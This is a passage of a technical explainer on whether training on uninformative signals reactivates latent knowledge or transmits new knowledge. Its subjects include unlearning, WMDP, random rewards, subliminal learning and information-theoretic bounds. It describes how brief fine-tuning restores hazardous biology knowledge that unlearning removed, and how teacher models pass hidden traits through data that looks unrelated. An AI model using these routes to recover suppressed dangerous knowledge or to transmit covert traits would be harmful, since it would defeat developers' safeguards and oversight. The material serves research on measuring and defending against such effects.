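# Reactivating Latent Knowledge and Transmitting New Knowledge Through Uninformative Training Signals

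## Background: how further training changes what a model can do

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it first on an enormous body of writing, then in shorter stages that fit it for particular uses. Since 2024, researchers have reported several cases in which a model improved a great deal at a task after further training on material that seemed to contain nothing about that task. These cases are surprising because one would expect each later stage to teach what its material contains, so that chemistry problems make a model better at chemistry.

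In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took a model that other researchers had trained to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology and restored most of that knowledge by fine-tuning on ten examples from outside the subject. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with rewards set by a coin flip. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to count letters, had it answer ordinary instructions, removed every answer with words related to counting or spelling, and trained a fresh copy on the rest. The fresh copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

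### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It has no separate list of facts that researchers can read, so they have to infer what it knows from its answers or from measurements of its inner workings.

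Pretraining sets the weights, which start out random. At each position in a passage, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. This takes a huge amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 550 billion tokens without aiming to match the best models of that size.

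Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It starts from the trained weights and can use the same procedure as the original training. The starting model is called the base model, and two models share a base if they start from the same weights. In the unlearning experiments of Łucki and colleagues, the fine-tuning sets had 5 to 1,000 examples, a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining.

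Fine-tuning may change every weight, but many of the experiments in this literature use a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A model's weights form large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes such a table, W, and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + B·A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, so the correction takes about 262,000 numbers, under 2% of the original. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. Researchers also choose which tables to correct. In some runs, Dubiński and colleagues corrected only the attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

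Even a small adapter can teach a model something new, rather than only adjust what it already does. With 50,000 examples and a rank-32 adapter on the attention layers alone, the same team taught a model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, an arbitrary function that no pretraining text could have described. The size of an adapter is therefore poor evidence of whether the knowledge in it is new.

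### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Fine-tuning on text trains a model to produce words that somebody has supplied, whereas reinforcement learning only scores what the model produces. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning well because a program, called the verifier, can check a final answer against the known one.

In each round of training, the model receives a question and writes several responses, known as rollouts. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update then makes the rollouts with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, the algorithm that Shao and colleagues used, samples multiple responses to the same prompt and updates the model on their relative rewards (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*). If two rollouts out of eight are right, the update makes those two more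 likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the question has no effect on the update.

In this loop, the model trains only on text that it wrote itself, and the verifier marks each answer right or wrong. So reinforcement learning works, at least at first, by shifting probability among things that the model could already write. Over hundreds of rounds the model can move quite far from where it began, so what it could already write is only a loose limit on what it can learn to write. To get a random reward, the experimenters keep the loop but replace the verifier with a coin flip, so the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is correct.

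### Distillation from a teacher

Training data can also come from another model. In distillation, a student model trains on data produced by a teacher model. The two common ways of doing this differ in how much information about the teacher they pass to the student.

The simpler way is to fine-tune the student on text sampled from the teacher. The richer way is to train the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. Suppose the teacher continues the list "river, stone" with "moss". The text contains only "moss", but the probabilities also show that "water" was nearly as likely and that "bridge" was less likely still. A change to the teacher's weights could alter these probabilities without changing any of the text it writes. In several experiments, Dubiński and colleagues gave the student the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. Letter counting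 passed to the student through sampled text alone, while the random-network task needed the probabilities.

Subliminal learning occurs when a student model picks up a trait or skill from teacher outputs that have no visible connection to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits the discovery to Cloud and colleagues in 2025 and reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Anyone could encounter the effect accidentally by training on text that a model has left on the web, but training on the teacher's probabilities requires access to them.

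### Keeping hazardous knowledge out: unlearning and filtering

A model pretrained on web text learns some of what that text says about pathogens and breaking into computers. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals (jailbreaks). Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge, and filtering the pretraining data tries to keep the model from learning it.

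Unlearning starts from a finished model. Researchers collect a forget set, made up of text on the subject that should go, and a retain set of text whose content should stay, and train on the two with opposite aims. The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It acts on the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer of the network hands to the next, and minimises a loss with two parts:

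L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is the average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain is the average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

M_updated(t) denotes the activations of the model in training, M_frozen(t) those of the original model, u a fixed random direction, c a scaling factor, and α the weight on retention. Training pushes the activations on text about, say, a dangerous virus towards a large, meaningless vector that the later layers can do little with, while keeping the activations on ordinary text where they were. Li and colleagues changed only three layers and conceded that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

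A developer would want unlearning because it is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from an already trained model, so that even a successful jailbreak could not elicit it.

Filtering removes data before a model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues checked every training document against a list of biology terms. Their strict filter removed any document containing two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. In a milder version of the filter, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some of them.

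A developer would want filtering most for a model whose weights it plans to publish. Anyone can fine-tune such a model, and knowledge it never acquired should be much harder to bring out than knowledge that later training has suppressed.

Filtering requires the developer to choose what to leave out before pretraining, and it can't remove knowledge from models that are already trained. Filters also make errors, and a model may be able to infer a missing fact from others left in the data. How much the resulting model knows therefore still has to be measured.

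### The two tests: WMDP and MATH-500

The usual measure of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still uses it as the standard benchmark and treats lower accuracy as stronger forgetting.

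The benchmark uses proxy questions because a public test of actual weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help, since building a weapon also takes the ability to put the pieces together. There is some evidence that proxy scores track knowledge of more sensitive material. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and one model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

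Each question has four options, so the baseline is the 25% a model would get by guessing. Researchers take the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would refuse to answer gets a score. Zephyr-7B, an open model used repeatedly in this work, scored 63.7% on the biology questions before RMU and 31.2% after. Its original score was a little under 40 points above guessing.

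O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. A model could therefore raise its score by learning how multiple-choice tests tend to look, without learning any biology. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, without ever showing the options side by side. A modest rise on the unmodified test may come from test-taking tricks, but a return to nearly the model's original score is harder to explain that way.

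MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model writes out a solution and a program checks the final answer, so blind guessing scores close to zero. Each problem is worth 0.2 points, so the gain of 21.4 points under random rewards is about 107 more problems solved.

The test's weakness is that its problems were public while the Qwen2.5-Math models, which show the striking gains, were being developed. Those models date from 2024, whereas Shao and colleagues trace the test to a 2021 paper and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces it to one from 2023. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that some of the problems ended up in the models' training data. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination, and it means that a higher score may reflect better recall rather than better mathematics.

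### Was the knowledge already there?

When a model improves after training on signals that seem uninformative, the cause may be reactivation, meaning the knowledge was already in its weights and the training only made it usable. Or it may be transmission, meaning the training added knowledge the model did not have, even though the training material looked unrelated.

The unlearning result looks much more like reactivation than new learning, since the model had scored well on the biology questions before anyone tried to remove the knowledge. The coin-flip case is less clear. Coin flips contain no information about which answers are right, but researchers disagree about what the training brought out, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, leaves the question open. Letter counting falls between these two cases. The correct counts in that test are spread evenly from 0 to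 10, so giving the same number every time would score about 9%. The student began at 27.3%, so it already had some of the skill, and Dubiński and colleagues interpret the result as the strengthening of an existing ability. They devised the random-network task because the student had no existing ability to strengthen in that case.

A test score taken before further training is not enough to predict how much a model will improve. Mao and colleagues took two snapshots of one model from different points in its early training, both with 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems, and gave them the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards. One snapshot reached 8.5% in its best run, and the other reached 55%. The difference between the snapshots was in their weights and was not reflected in their initial scores.

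Hazardous knowledge presents the same difficulty. Two models might both score 30% on the biology questions of WMDP, one because its developer unlearned the subject and the other because its developer filtered it out of the pretraining data. A little fine-tuning on unrelated text could restore the knowledge in the unlearned model. The filtered model could gain it this way only if the filter left the knowledge recoverable, or if the new text transmits biology that people can't detect by reading it.

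## What makes a training signal uninformative

Researchers who call a training signal uninformative may mean that a person reading it sees no connection with the knowledge in question, as with recipes and virology. They may instead mean that the signal is statistically independent of that knowledge, so nobody could learn anything about the knowledge from it, even with unlimited time and computing power. A signal can look irrelevant to every reader and still depend on the knowledge, so only statistical independence rules out the signal as the source of what a model has gained.

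### Number lists and a hidden prompt

Subliminal learning shows that a signal can be uninformative in one sense and informative in the other. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model that preferred owls write number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. (The peer-reviewed version is *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.) A reader would find nothing about owls in the numbers, but the numbers depend on the preference because it slightly shifted the probabilities from which the teacher drew them.

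In many of these experiments the teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts. For that set-up, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* contains a short proof that the numbers identify the prompt. Write s* for the teacher's prompt and p(· | x, s) for the probabilities that the base model gives to its possible responses to a query x under a prompt s. Now try out any candidate prompt s and measure its loss, that is, how badly the model predicts the teacher's responses under it. Averaged over queries, the loss splits into two parts:

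loss(s) = H( p(· | x, s*) ) + KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

H is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which measures how unpredictable they are and is the same for every candidate prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The teacher's own prompt therefore has the lowest loss, and under mild conditions on the weights no other prompt matches it. With unlimited data, the number lists would determine the prompt's exact wording. Real experiments use a finite sample and discard badly formatted responses, so the proof is a guide to what the data contain but doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it.

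The same team tried to extract it with a method called SALVE, which freezes the model, puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and tunes them until the model predicts the number lists as well as it can. The model then puts those vectors into words, and the method keeps the sentences that lower the loss. On lists from teachers instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases. A search driven by a separate language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which was given samples of the lists and the scores of its earlier guesses, named it in none of 20. It once guessed that the teacher was a "strict numeric puzzle solver", which fairly describes what a person would see in the data.

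In ordinary prose too, a text's meaning is a poor guide to whether it depends on the teacher's trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a study of paraphrases, reports that the strength of the effect hardly varied with the subject of the text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the paraphrased text was unrelated to the trait and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) locates the information in the teacher's precise patterns of activation. In its experiments, the direction in which the data would push a model's weights aligned with the vector that the researchers had added to the teacher's activations to create the trait.

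A training signal can depend on a trait without passing it on to the student. SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that did not change the student's preference at all. Dependence on the trait makes transmission possible, but how the student trains determines whether it happens.

### The argument for arbitrary facts

The case for reactivation rests on an argument from information theory. It works for arbitrary facts, those that nobody could deduce from anything else, such as the exact year in which some organisation began. Take a question with four possible years, all equally likely to someone who hasn't seen the answer. The argument uses these symbols:

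- K is the fact, treated as a random quantity with four possible values.
- W0 is the student's weights before the further training.
- S is the signal, meaning everything that reaches the student from outside during that training, the questions as well as the rewards.
- U is the chance involved in training, such as the order of the examples and the random draws behind each rollout.
- W1 is the student's weights after the training.
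- I(K; W) is the mutual information between K and W, the number of bits by which seeing W would reduce one's uncertainty about K.

If four years are equally likely, the uncertainty about the year is 2 bits. I(K; W0) is therefore 0 bits if the starting weights contain no information about the year and 2 bits if they determine it.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) treats a settled fact as random by considering how a model's weights would differ if the fact were different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the web would have given that year and pretraining would have produced predictably different weights, so the weights contain information about the year. Deeb and Roger define a fact as removed when the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with the answer.

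The argument needs two premises. One is that training computes W1 from W0, S and U and from nothing else, which holds for any procedure as long as S really includes everything from outside. The other is that S and U are independent of K given W0, so that someone who already had the starting weights would learn nothing more about the fact from the signal. Then:

I(K; W1) ≤ I(K; W0, S, U)

I(K; W0, S, U) = I(K; W0) + I(K; S, U | W0) = I(K; W0) + 0

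The first line is the data processing inequality, by which a calculation cannot yield more information about K than its inputs contain. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses it in a related setting, where a bound on how much a cleaned dataset leaks about a feature also applies to every model or prediction derived from that dataset. The second line splits the information in the inputs into what the starting weights contain and what the signal adds. The second premise sets the added information to zero, so the two lines together give I(K; W1) ≤ I(K; W0).

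So if the student can reliably answer the question after training on an independent signal, its starting weights already held the answer. The inequality limits the information in the weights but not the score, so a model can go from guessing to answering perfectly if the answer was already in its weights but it couldn't retrieve it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate bounds for the information an observer can get from an unlearned model's outputs and the information in its hidden activations. The first may shrink almost to nothing, while the second stays above a fixed minimum.

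The argument fails without the words "given W0". Suppose the weights hold that two countries signed a treaty eleven years after a certain bridge opened, and the new training text mentions that the bridge opened in 1937. The text has nothing to do with treaties, but together with the weights it determines that the treaty was signed in 1948. Conversely, a student's own rollouts may contain a lot of information about K, but training on them adds none, because all of it came from W0.

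If the signal does depend on K, the same two lines show that the student can gain at most I(K; S, U | W0), the information the signal contains about the fact beyond what the starting weights held.

### Five signals and what they depend on

The cases in this literature differ in what the signal depends on, apart from chance.

| Signal | What it depends on | Independent of an arbitrary fact, given W0? |
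|---|---|---|
| Text written without regard to the student | The world as its writers knew it | Yes, if it neither states the fact nor completes it |
| Coin-flip reward | Nothing | Yes, if the questions are also independent |
| Reward for wrong answers | The answer key | No |
| Reward for format | The student's own response | Yes, if the questions are also independent |
| A teacher's unrelated text | The teacher's weights | Only if the teacher holds nothing about the fact that the student lacks |

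Ordinary text, such as an encyclopedia article on another subject, is usually independent of the knowledge being tested, though this has to be checked. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines benign relearning data as data that shares no items with the material the model is supposed to have forgotten. This is a weaker condition than independence, since two sets of documents can have no items in common and still overlap in what they imply. The paper adds that a model retrained without the forgotten material should ideally not recover it from such data, which gives a practical way to check.

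Deeb and Roger ran such a check with randomly generated names and birth years. They took a model that had never seen these pairs, trained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score on the four-choice questions was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Learning some of the birth years was practically no help with the others, as expected for facts chosen at random.

Coin-flip rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but the questions are also part of the training signal. Mao and colleagues separated the two by replacing the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation in any run exceeded 23%. The instruction indicated which ability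 the task called for without giving any answers.

Rewarding wrong answers is more informative than rewarding responses by coin flip, because whoever sets the reward has to know the right answer. The simplest version gives 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one, so it contains exactly the same information as the usual reward. In another version, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each training question as its label, kept only the questions on which that label was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it.

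Suppose a student is trained on a deliberately wrong answer to a four-choice question about an arbitrary year. For anyone who knows the label was chosen to be wrong, it rules out one year and leaves three, which gives log2(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, of information. Training would push the student towards the wrong year, lowering its score while adding information to its weights. A low score after such training therefore doesn't show that the signal was uninformative.

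Shao and colleagues' format reward gave a 1 to every response with at least one non-empty box, the notation in which the system prompt asks the model to put its final answer. This reward depends only on the response. It may still correlate with correctness, if only because a response that contains a box has usually finished. But both the response and the correlation come from the model's weights, so the reward can't supply an arbitrary fact that the weights lacked. The same is true of a reward based on agreement with the model's own majority answer.

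A teacher generates text from its own weights, so if it was trained on K, its text can depend on K by a route that doesn't pass through W0, whatever the text is about. The second premise then fails. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, used an arbitrary K, a network defined by 420 randomly chosen numbers. They removed every digit and every word connected with the task, then trained a student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. The student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 27% for a linear fit to the true examples and 92% for the teacher.

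A student trained only on the sampled words explained none of the variation, but it learned the answer format of four whole numbers. The base model produced that format in only 3 of 3,000 attempts, so the sampled text carried some information about the task. Sampled words can carry less information than probabilities can.

When the teacher is an unmodified copy of the base model, its text depends on W0 and chance, so the premise holds again. Dubiński and colleagues ran this control in their letter-counting experiment, using the same prompts, settings and random seed. A student trained on the unmodified model's answers scored 26.6%, about the same as before training.

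### Dates and sums

The argument so far covers facts that nobody could deduce. A mathematics problem is different because the question determines the answer. Information theorists write this as

H(Y | X) = 0

where X is the question, Y its answer, and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains about Y for someone who has seen X and can compute without limit. The sum 47 + 85 already contains 132. The question "In which year did the World Health Organization begin?" does not contain 1948.

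Someone who adds badly can therefore improve by working through examples and noticing which habits lead to consistent results, without seeing an answer key, but no amount of such practice would bring them closer to a date they had never come across. The data processing inequality still holds for sums, but it doesn't rule out this improvement, because there was no missing information for the training to supply. So a gain in arithmetic can't show that the arithmetic was already in the weights in the sense that a date would have to be.

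Practice changes how much of the information the model can use. Mao and colleagues describe this using predictive 𝒱-information, which measures how well a restricted set of predictors, 𝒱, can predict the answer from a representation. For a person who can only read off digits, the written-out result is very useful and the unworked sum is of little use, though both determine the same number. Computation can increase usable information even though it never increases ordinary mutual information, and training may raise the usable amount while the total stays the same.

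Reactivation can therefore mean something looser for a skill than for a fact. If a model recovers a date after training on an independent signal, the date was already in its weights. If its arithmetic improves, the weights may have held a working method that the model seldom used, or only pieces that the training assembled into one. Mao and colleagues likewise note that their results do not establish that a complete procedure existed unchanged in the starting model.

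Hazardous knowledge includes both isolated facts and skills, and the WMDP benchmark tests both. Deeb and Roger had to prune it because they wanted questions that a model couldn't answer by learning the answers to the rest. Some WMDP questions were skill-based, and several drew on the same piece of information. Deeb and Roger also concede that their method can't evaluate the unlearning of a capability such as coding, because capabilities are hard to divide into independent parts. For the same reason, proving that a signal is independent of every fact in a field wouldn't show that training on it can't improve a model's reasoning about the field.

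### Swapping the verifier

For skills, a different guarantee is available. It concerns the reward rather than the weights, and Mao and colleagues prove it for coin-flip training. Let X be a question, C the correctness of the model's response to it and R the coin flip. If each flip is independent of the question, the response and everything that has happened in the run, then

I(R; C | X, the run so far) = 0

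and the reward contains no information about which responses are correct. That much follows almost from the definition of a coin flip. The second half of the theorem covers the entire course of training: if no training decision uses the verifier, then exchanging it for any other verifier leaves the probabilities of all possible runs unchanged.

The proof compares two runs that start from the same weights and use the same question order, random numbers for sampling, and coin flips. One run has the true answer key, and the other has a key in which every answer is wrong. At the first step, the two models write the same responses because their weights and random numbers match. The answer key is never used in the calculation, so the same coin flips give both runs the same rewards and updates. Both runs then start the second step with identical weights, and the same reasoning applies to every later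 step.

Suppose, then, that a model gets better at arithmetic under coin-flip rewards. It would have changed in exactly the same way if the verifier had been checking for some other arithmetic, in which 47 and 85 made 131. Whatever made the model better at the real kind must have come from its starting weights or from the questions. (How coin flips move the weights usefully at all is a puzzle about the training algorithm, GRPO, since before any clipping or rescaling its updates under fair coin flips average out to zero.)

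An experiment could break the theorem's conditions without anyone noticing. Stopping a run when its test accuracy peaks uses the verifier, and so does dropping the questions that the model already gets right. A list of rewards that is half ones and half zeros doesn't qualify as uninformative if somebody compiled it from the answer key, however random it looks. The theorem also takes the starting model and the training recipe as given, so if the experimenters had earlier chosen the learning rate by looking at labelled results, it doesn't cover the information about the answers that this choice let in.

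The same step-by-step proof works for a format reward, because the two runs would write the same responses and so earn the same rewards. But a format reward, unlike a coin flip, can correlate with correctness. A training procedure can therefore make no use of the answer key and still push a model towards correct answers, if the model's correct responses happen to share a visible feature that the experimenters reward. Of the rewards in the table, only the coin flip also rules this out.

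Mao and colleagues want the guarantee because of a long-standing problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to find out what the model knows. A probe learns from labelled examples, so a good score may mean either that the model already had the knowledge or that the probe learned the task from the labels. Training with coin flips avoids this problem because it provides no labels to learn from.

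### Choosing the best of several runs

Results under random rewards vary widely from run to run, and researchers often report the best run. To find it, they have to score every run against the correct answers, which lets in information that the training excluded. Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of N finished runs can add at most log2 N bits of information about the answers, because the choice amounts to picking a number from 1 to N. For eight runs, the limit is 3 bits.

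An example shows how this looks on a test. Take 100 four-choice questions about arbitrary facts and a model that holds none of them. Train it eight times with coin flips, independently, so that each resulting model is still guessing. The number of correct answers in one run follows a binomial distribution, with

mean = 100 × 0.25 = 25

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 25 + 1.42 × 4.3, or 31. A researcher who reports the best run would see an average gain of six points from a procedure that taught the model nothing. The effect grows slowly with the number of runs, and the best of a hundred would average about 36.

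These six points fit within the 3 bits. For independent four-choice facts, an average score of a (as a fraction) requires at least

a · log2(a / 0.25) + (1 − a) · log2((1 − a) / 0.75)

bits per question, a standard result of information theory. At a = 0.31 this comes to about 1.3 bits for the whole test, while 3 bits would be enough for an average of at most 34. So a model that reaches 50 on such a test, which takes about 21 bits, can't owe it to choosing among eight runs.

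Mao and colleagues warn that their limit on bits doesn't limit the improvement in score, since a single bit can select a perfect candidate over a poor one. This is consistent with the calculation above, which assumes that every candidate is guessing. When the starting model already has relevant knowledge, results can differ widely between runs. In one of their experiments, a model that began at 13.5% on arithmetic was trained 16 times with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run ended at 80%. Lucky selection can't raise a guessing model to that score, so that run had brought out an ability that most of the others had not. Such a result is only occasional, and someone who ran the training once should expect something closer to the average.

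Selection bias is easy to remove. One can test the chosen run on fresh questions, where a guesser should score about 25%, or report the average of all the runs. One can also put a comparison model through the same selection, as Deeb and Roger did with their random birthdays. They tried six learning rates, scored the model after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result. A guesser's score on 157 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the 31.2% that their untaught model reached is roughly what guessing would give after that much selection.

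## Latent and absent knowledge, and the tests that tell them apart

If a model can name arbitrary dates after training on a signal that is independent of them, its weights must have held those dates before that training. Most real cases are less clear, because the signal may depend on the facts in a way nobody noticed, some of the facts may be guessable, or the weights may hold only part of an answer. To tell reactivation from transmission in these cases, researchers need a more exact definition of "latent" and comparisons between models that a single test can't distinguish.

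### Why a model might fail a question

If a model cannot give the year a dam opened (1931), its weights could be in any of four states.

Eliciting latent knowledge may take only a better prompt. For example, a model might give the wrong year for one wording of a question and the right year for another, or refuse a request until someone rephrases it. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) reviews work in which models contradicted themselves when researchers paraphrased a question, and in which trained probes brought out more facts than fixed prompts had.

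The year may be latent, meaning that no prompt people have tried brings it out, but the model produces it after some change that doesn't supply the year.

The weights may store facts that together imply the year the dam opened, such as that it opened six years before a certain railway closed and that the railway closed in 1937. In the information-theoretic sense, the weights contain the year because they determine it. But no single stored fact gives the date, so removing it would require breaking the link between two harmless facts.

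Or the year may be absent, meaning the weights contain neither the year nor anything that implies it. The model can then only guess until somebody supplies the answer.

Whether a failure counts as a prompting problem or as latent knowledge depends on how hard people have tried to elicit the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how hard eliciting it can be. The paper defines a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. It takes pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer, and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the method scores the correct answer higher. An external method may use only the probabilities that the model gives to words, while an internal method may also use the model's activations. The internal method in this paper was a linear classifier trained on those activations.

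On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the internal method found more knowledge than any external one in all three models tested. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts, so a test based only on the model's answers would have counted those facts as absent.

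### Storage and access

So the amount of knowledge found depends on the method used to read it. Mutual information can't express this, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them. Their remedy is the predictive 𝒱-information mentioned earlier, where 𝒱 is the set of predictors that the reader may use. They define

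H_𝒱(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log2 f[x](y) that any predictor f in 𝒱 can achieve

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

Here X might be the model's activations as it processes a question, and Y the answer. Predictor f gives the right answer probability f[x](y), and ∅ means that it receives no input. The difference, called the predictive 𝒱-information, is the number of bits about Y that a reader limited to 𝒱 can extract from X.

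For questions like the one about the dam, each with four equally likely years, the best predictor without any input has 2 bits of uncertainty. If 𝒱 contains only linear classifiers, and even the best of them gives the right year a probability of 0.25, the 𝒱-information is zero. If 𝒱 also includes small neural networks, the best of which gives the right year a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is −log2 0.9, or 0.15 bits, so the 𝒱-information from the same activations is 1.85 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise describes how a representation that encodes an answer in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with that answer but very little usable information.

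Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text can make an answer already stored in its weights easier to read out.

### Reachability

𝒱-information describes a fixed reader and a fixed representation, whereas further training changes the model itself. For that case, Mao and colleagues define reachability, the best average score that a stated kind of training can get from a model:

Reach_B(θ0) = sup over 𝒜 in 𝔄 of E_U[ J(𝒜_B(θ0; U)) ]

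- θ0 is the starting model.
- J is its score on the task.
- B is the training budget, for example 500 updates.
- 𝔄 is the set of allowed training procedures, which fixes the data, the supervision, the permitted changes to the weights and the rules for stopping and for choosing a result.
- U is the chance involved in training. E_U averages over it, so one lucky run doesn't count as the model's reachable score.
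- "sup" takes the best of the allowed procedures.

Subtracting the starting score J(θ0) gives the reachable gain.

A high reachable score doesn't show that knowledge is latent, because the score depends on which procedures 𝔄 allows. If 𝔄 includes training on an encyclopedia entry about the dam, every model can reach 1931, even one whose weights had no trace of it. A claim that knowledge is latent therefore has to limit 𝔄 to signals that are independent of the knowledge, given the starting weights. Mao and colleagues apply such a limit to skills by excluding any procedure that uses the answer key. But a narrow set can miss latent knowledge. From the same starting weights, one of their checkpoints improved greatly when they rewarded correct answers and hardly at all under coin-flip rewards.

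The training budget also matters. A model might recover one date after training on ten passages of unrelated prose, which anyone with a rented computer could do, and another only after a million updates. Both dates were in the weights, but an estimate of what an attacker can do should treat them differently. With no limit on the budget, "latent" would cover everything the weights determine, however deeply encoded.

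A well-formed claim would therefore be, for example, that a model's knowledge of a subject is latent relative to low-rank fine-tuning on up to 1,000 passages of unrelated text. One success under such a rule shows that the weights held the knowledge. Failures are much weaker evidence of absence, because knowledge is reachable if any allowed procedure recovers it, and an experiment tries only a few of them. Showing that the knowledge is absent requires other evidence, such as the history of the training data or a comparison with a model that cannot have had the knowledge.

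### Has the probe learned the task?

Training with coin flips avoids the worry that a probe may learn the task from its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives a way to measure how much an ordinary probe can learn from its labels, using probes that predict parts of speech from a model's activations.

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The activations can't encode an arbitrary assignment made after the model finished training, so a probe that does well on it must have memorised it. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0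 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, so the difference in how much they could memorise showed up only on the control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to this one. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives each word a single tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task no longer resembles language. A control is more convincing if it targets the particular shortcut that researchers suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's intermediate states will recover a right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting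 a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperform it.

The worry is greater for fine-tuning, which adjusts far more parameters than a linear probe does. A low-rank adapter learned the random network described earlier, which no model could have known in advance. A high score after fine-tuning on labelled examples of a task is therefore weak evidence that the starting model could do the task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that low selectivity doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing either.

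### The tests

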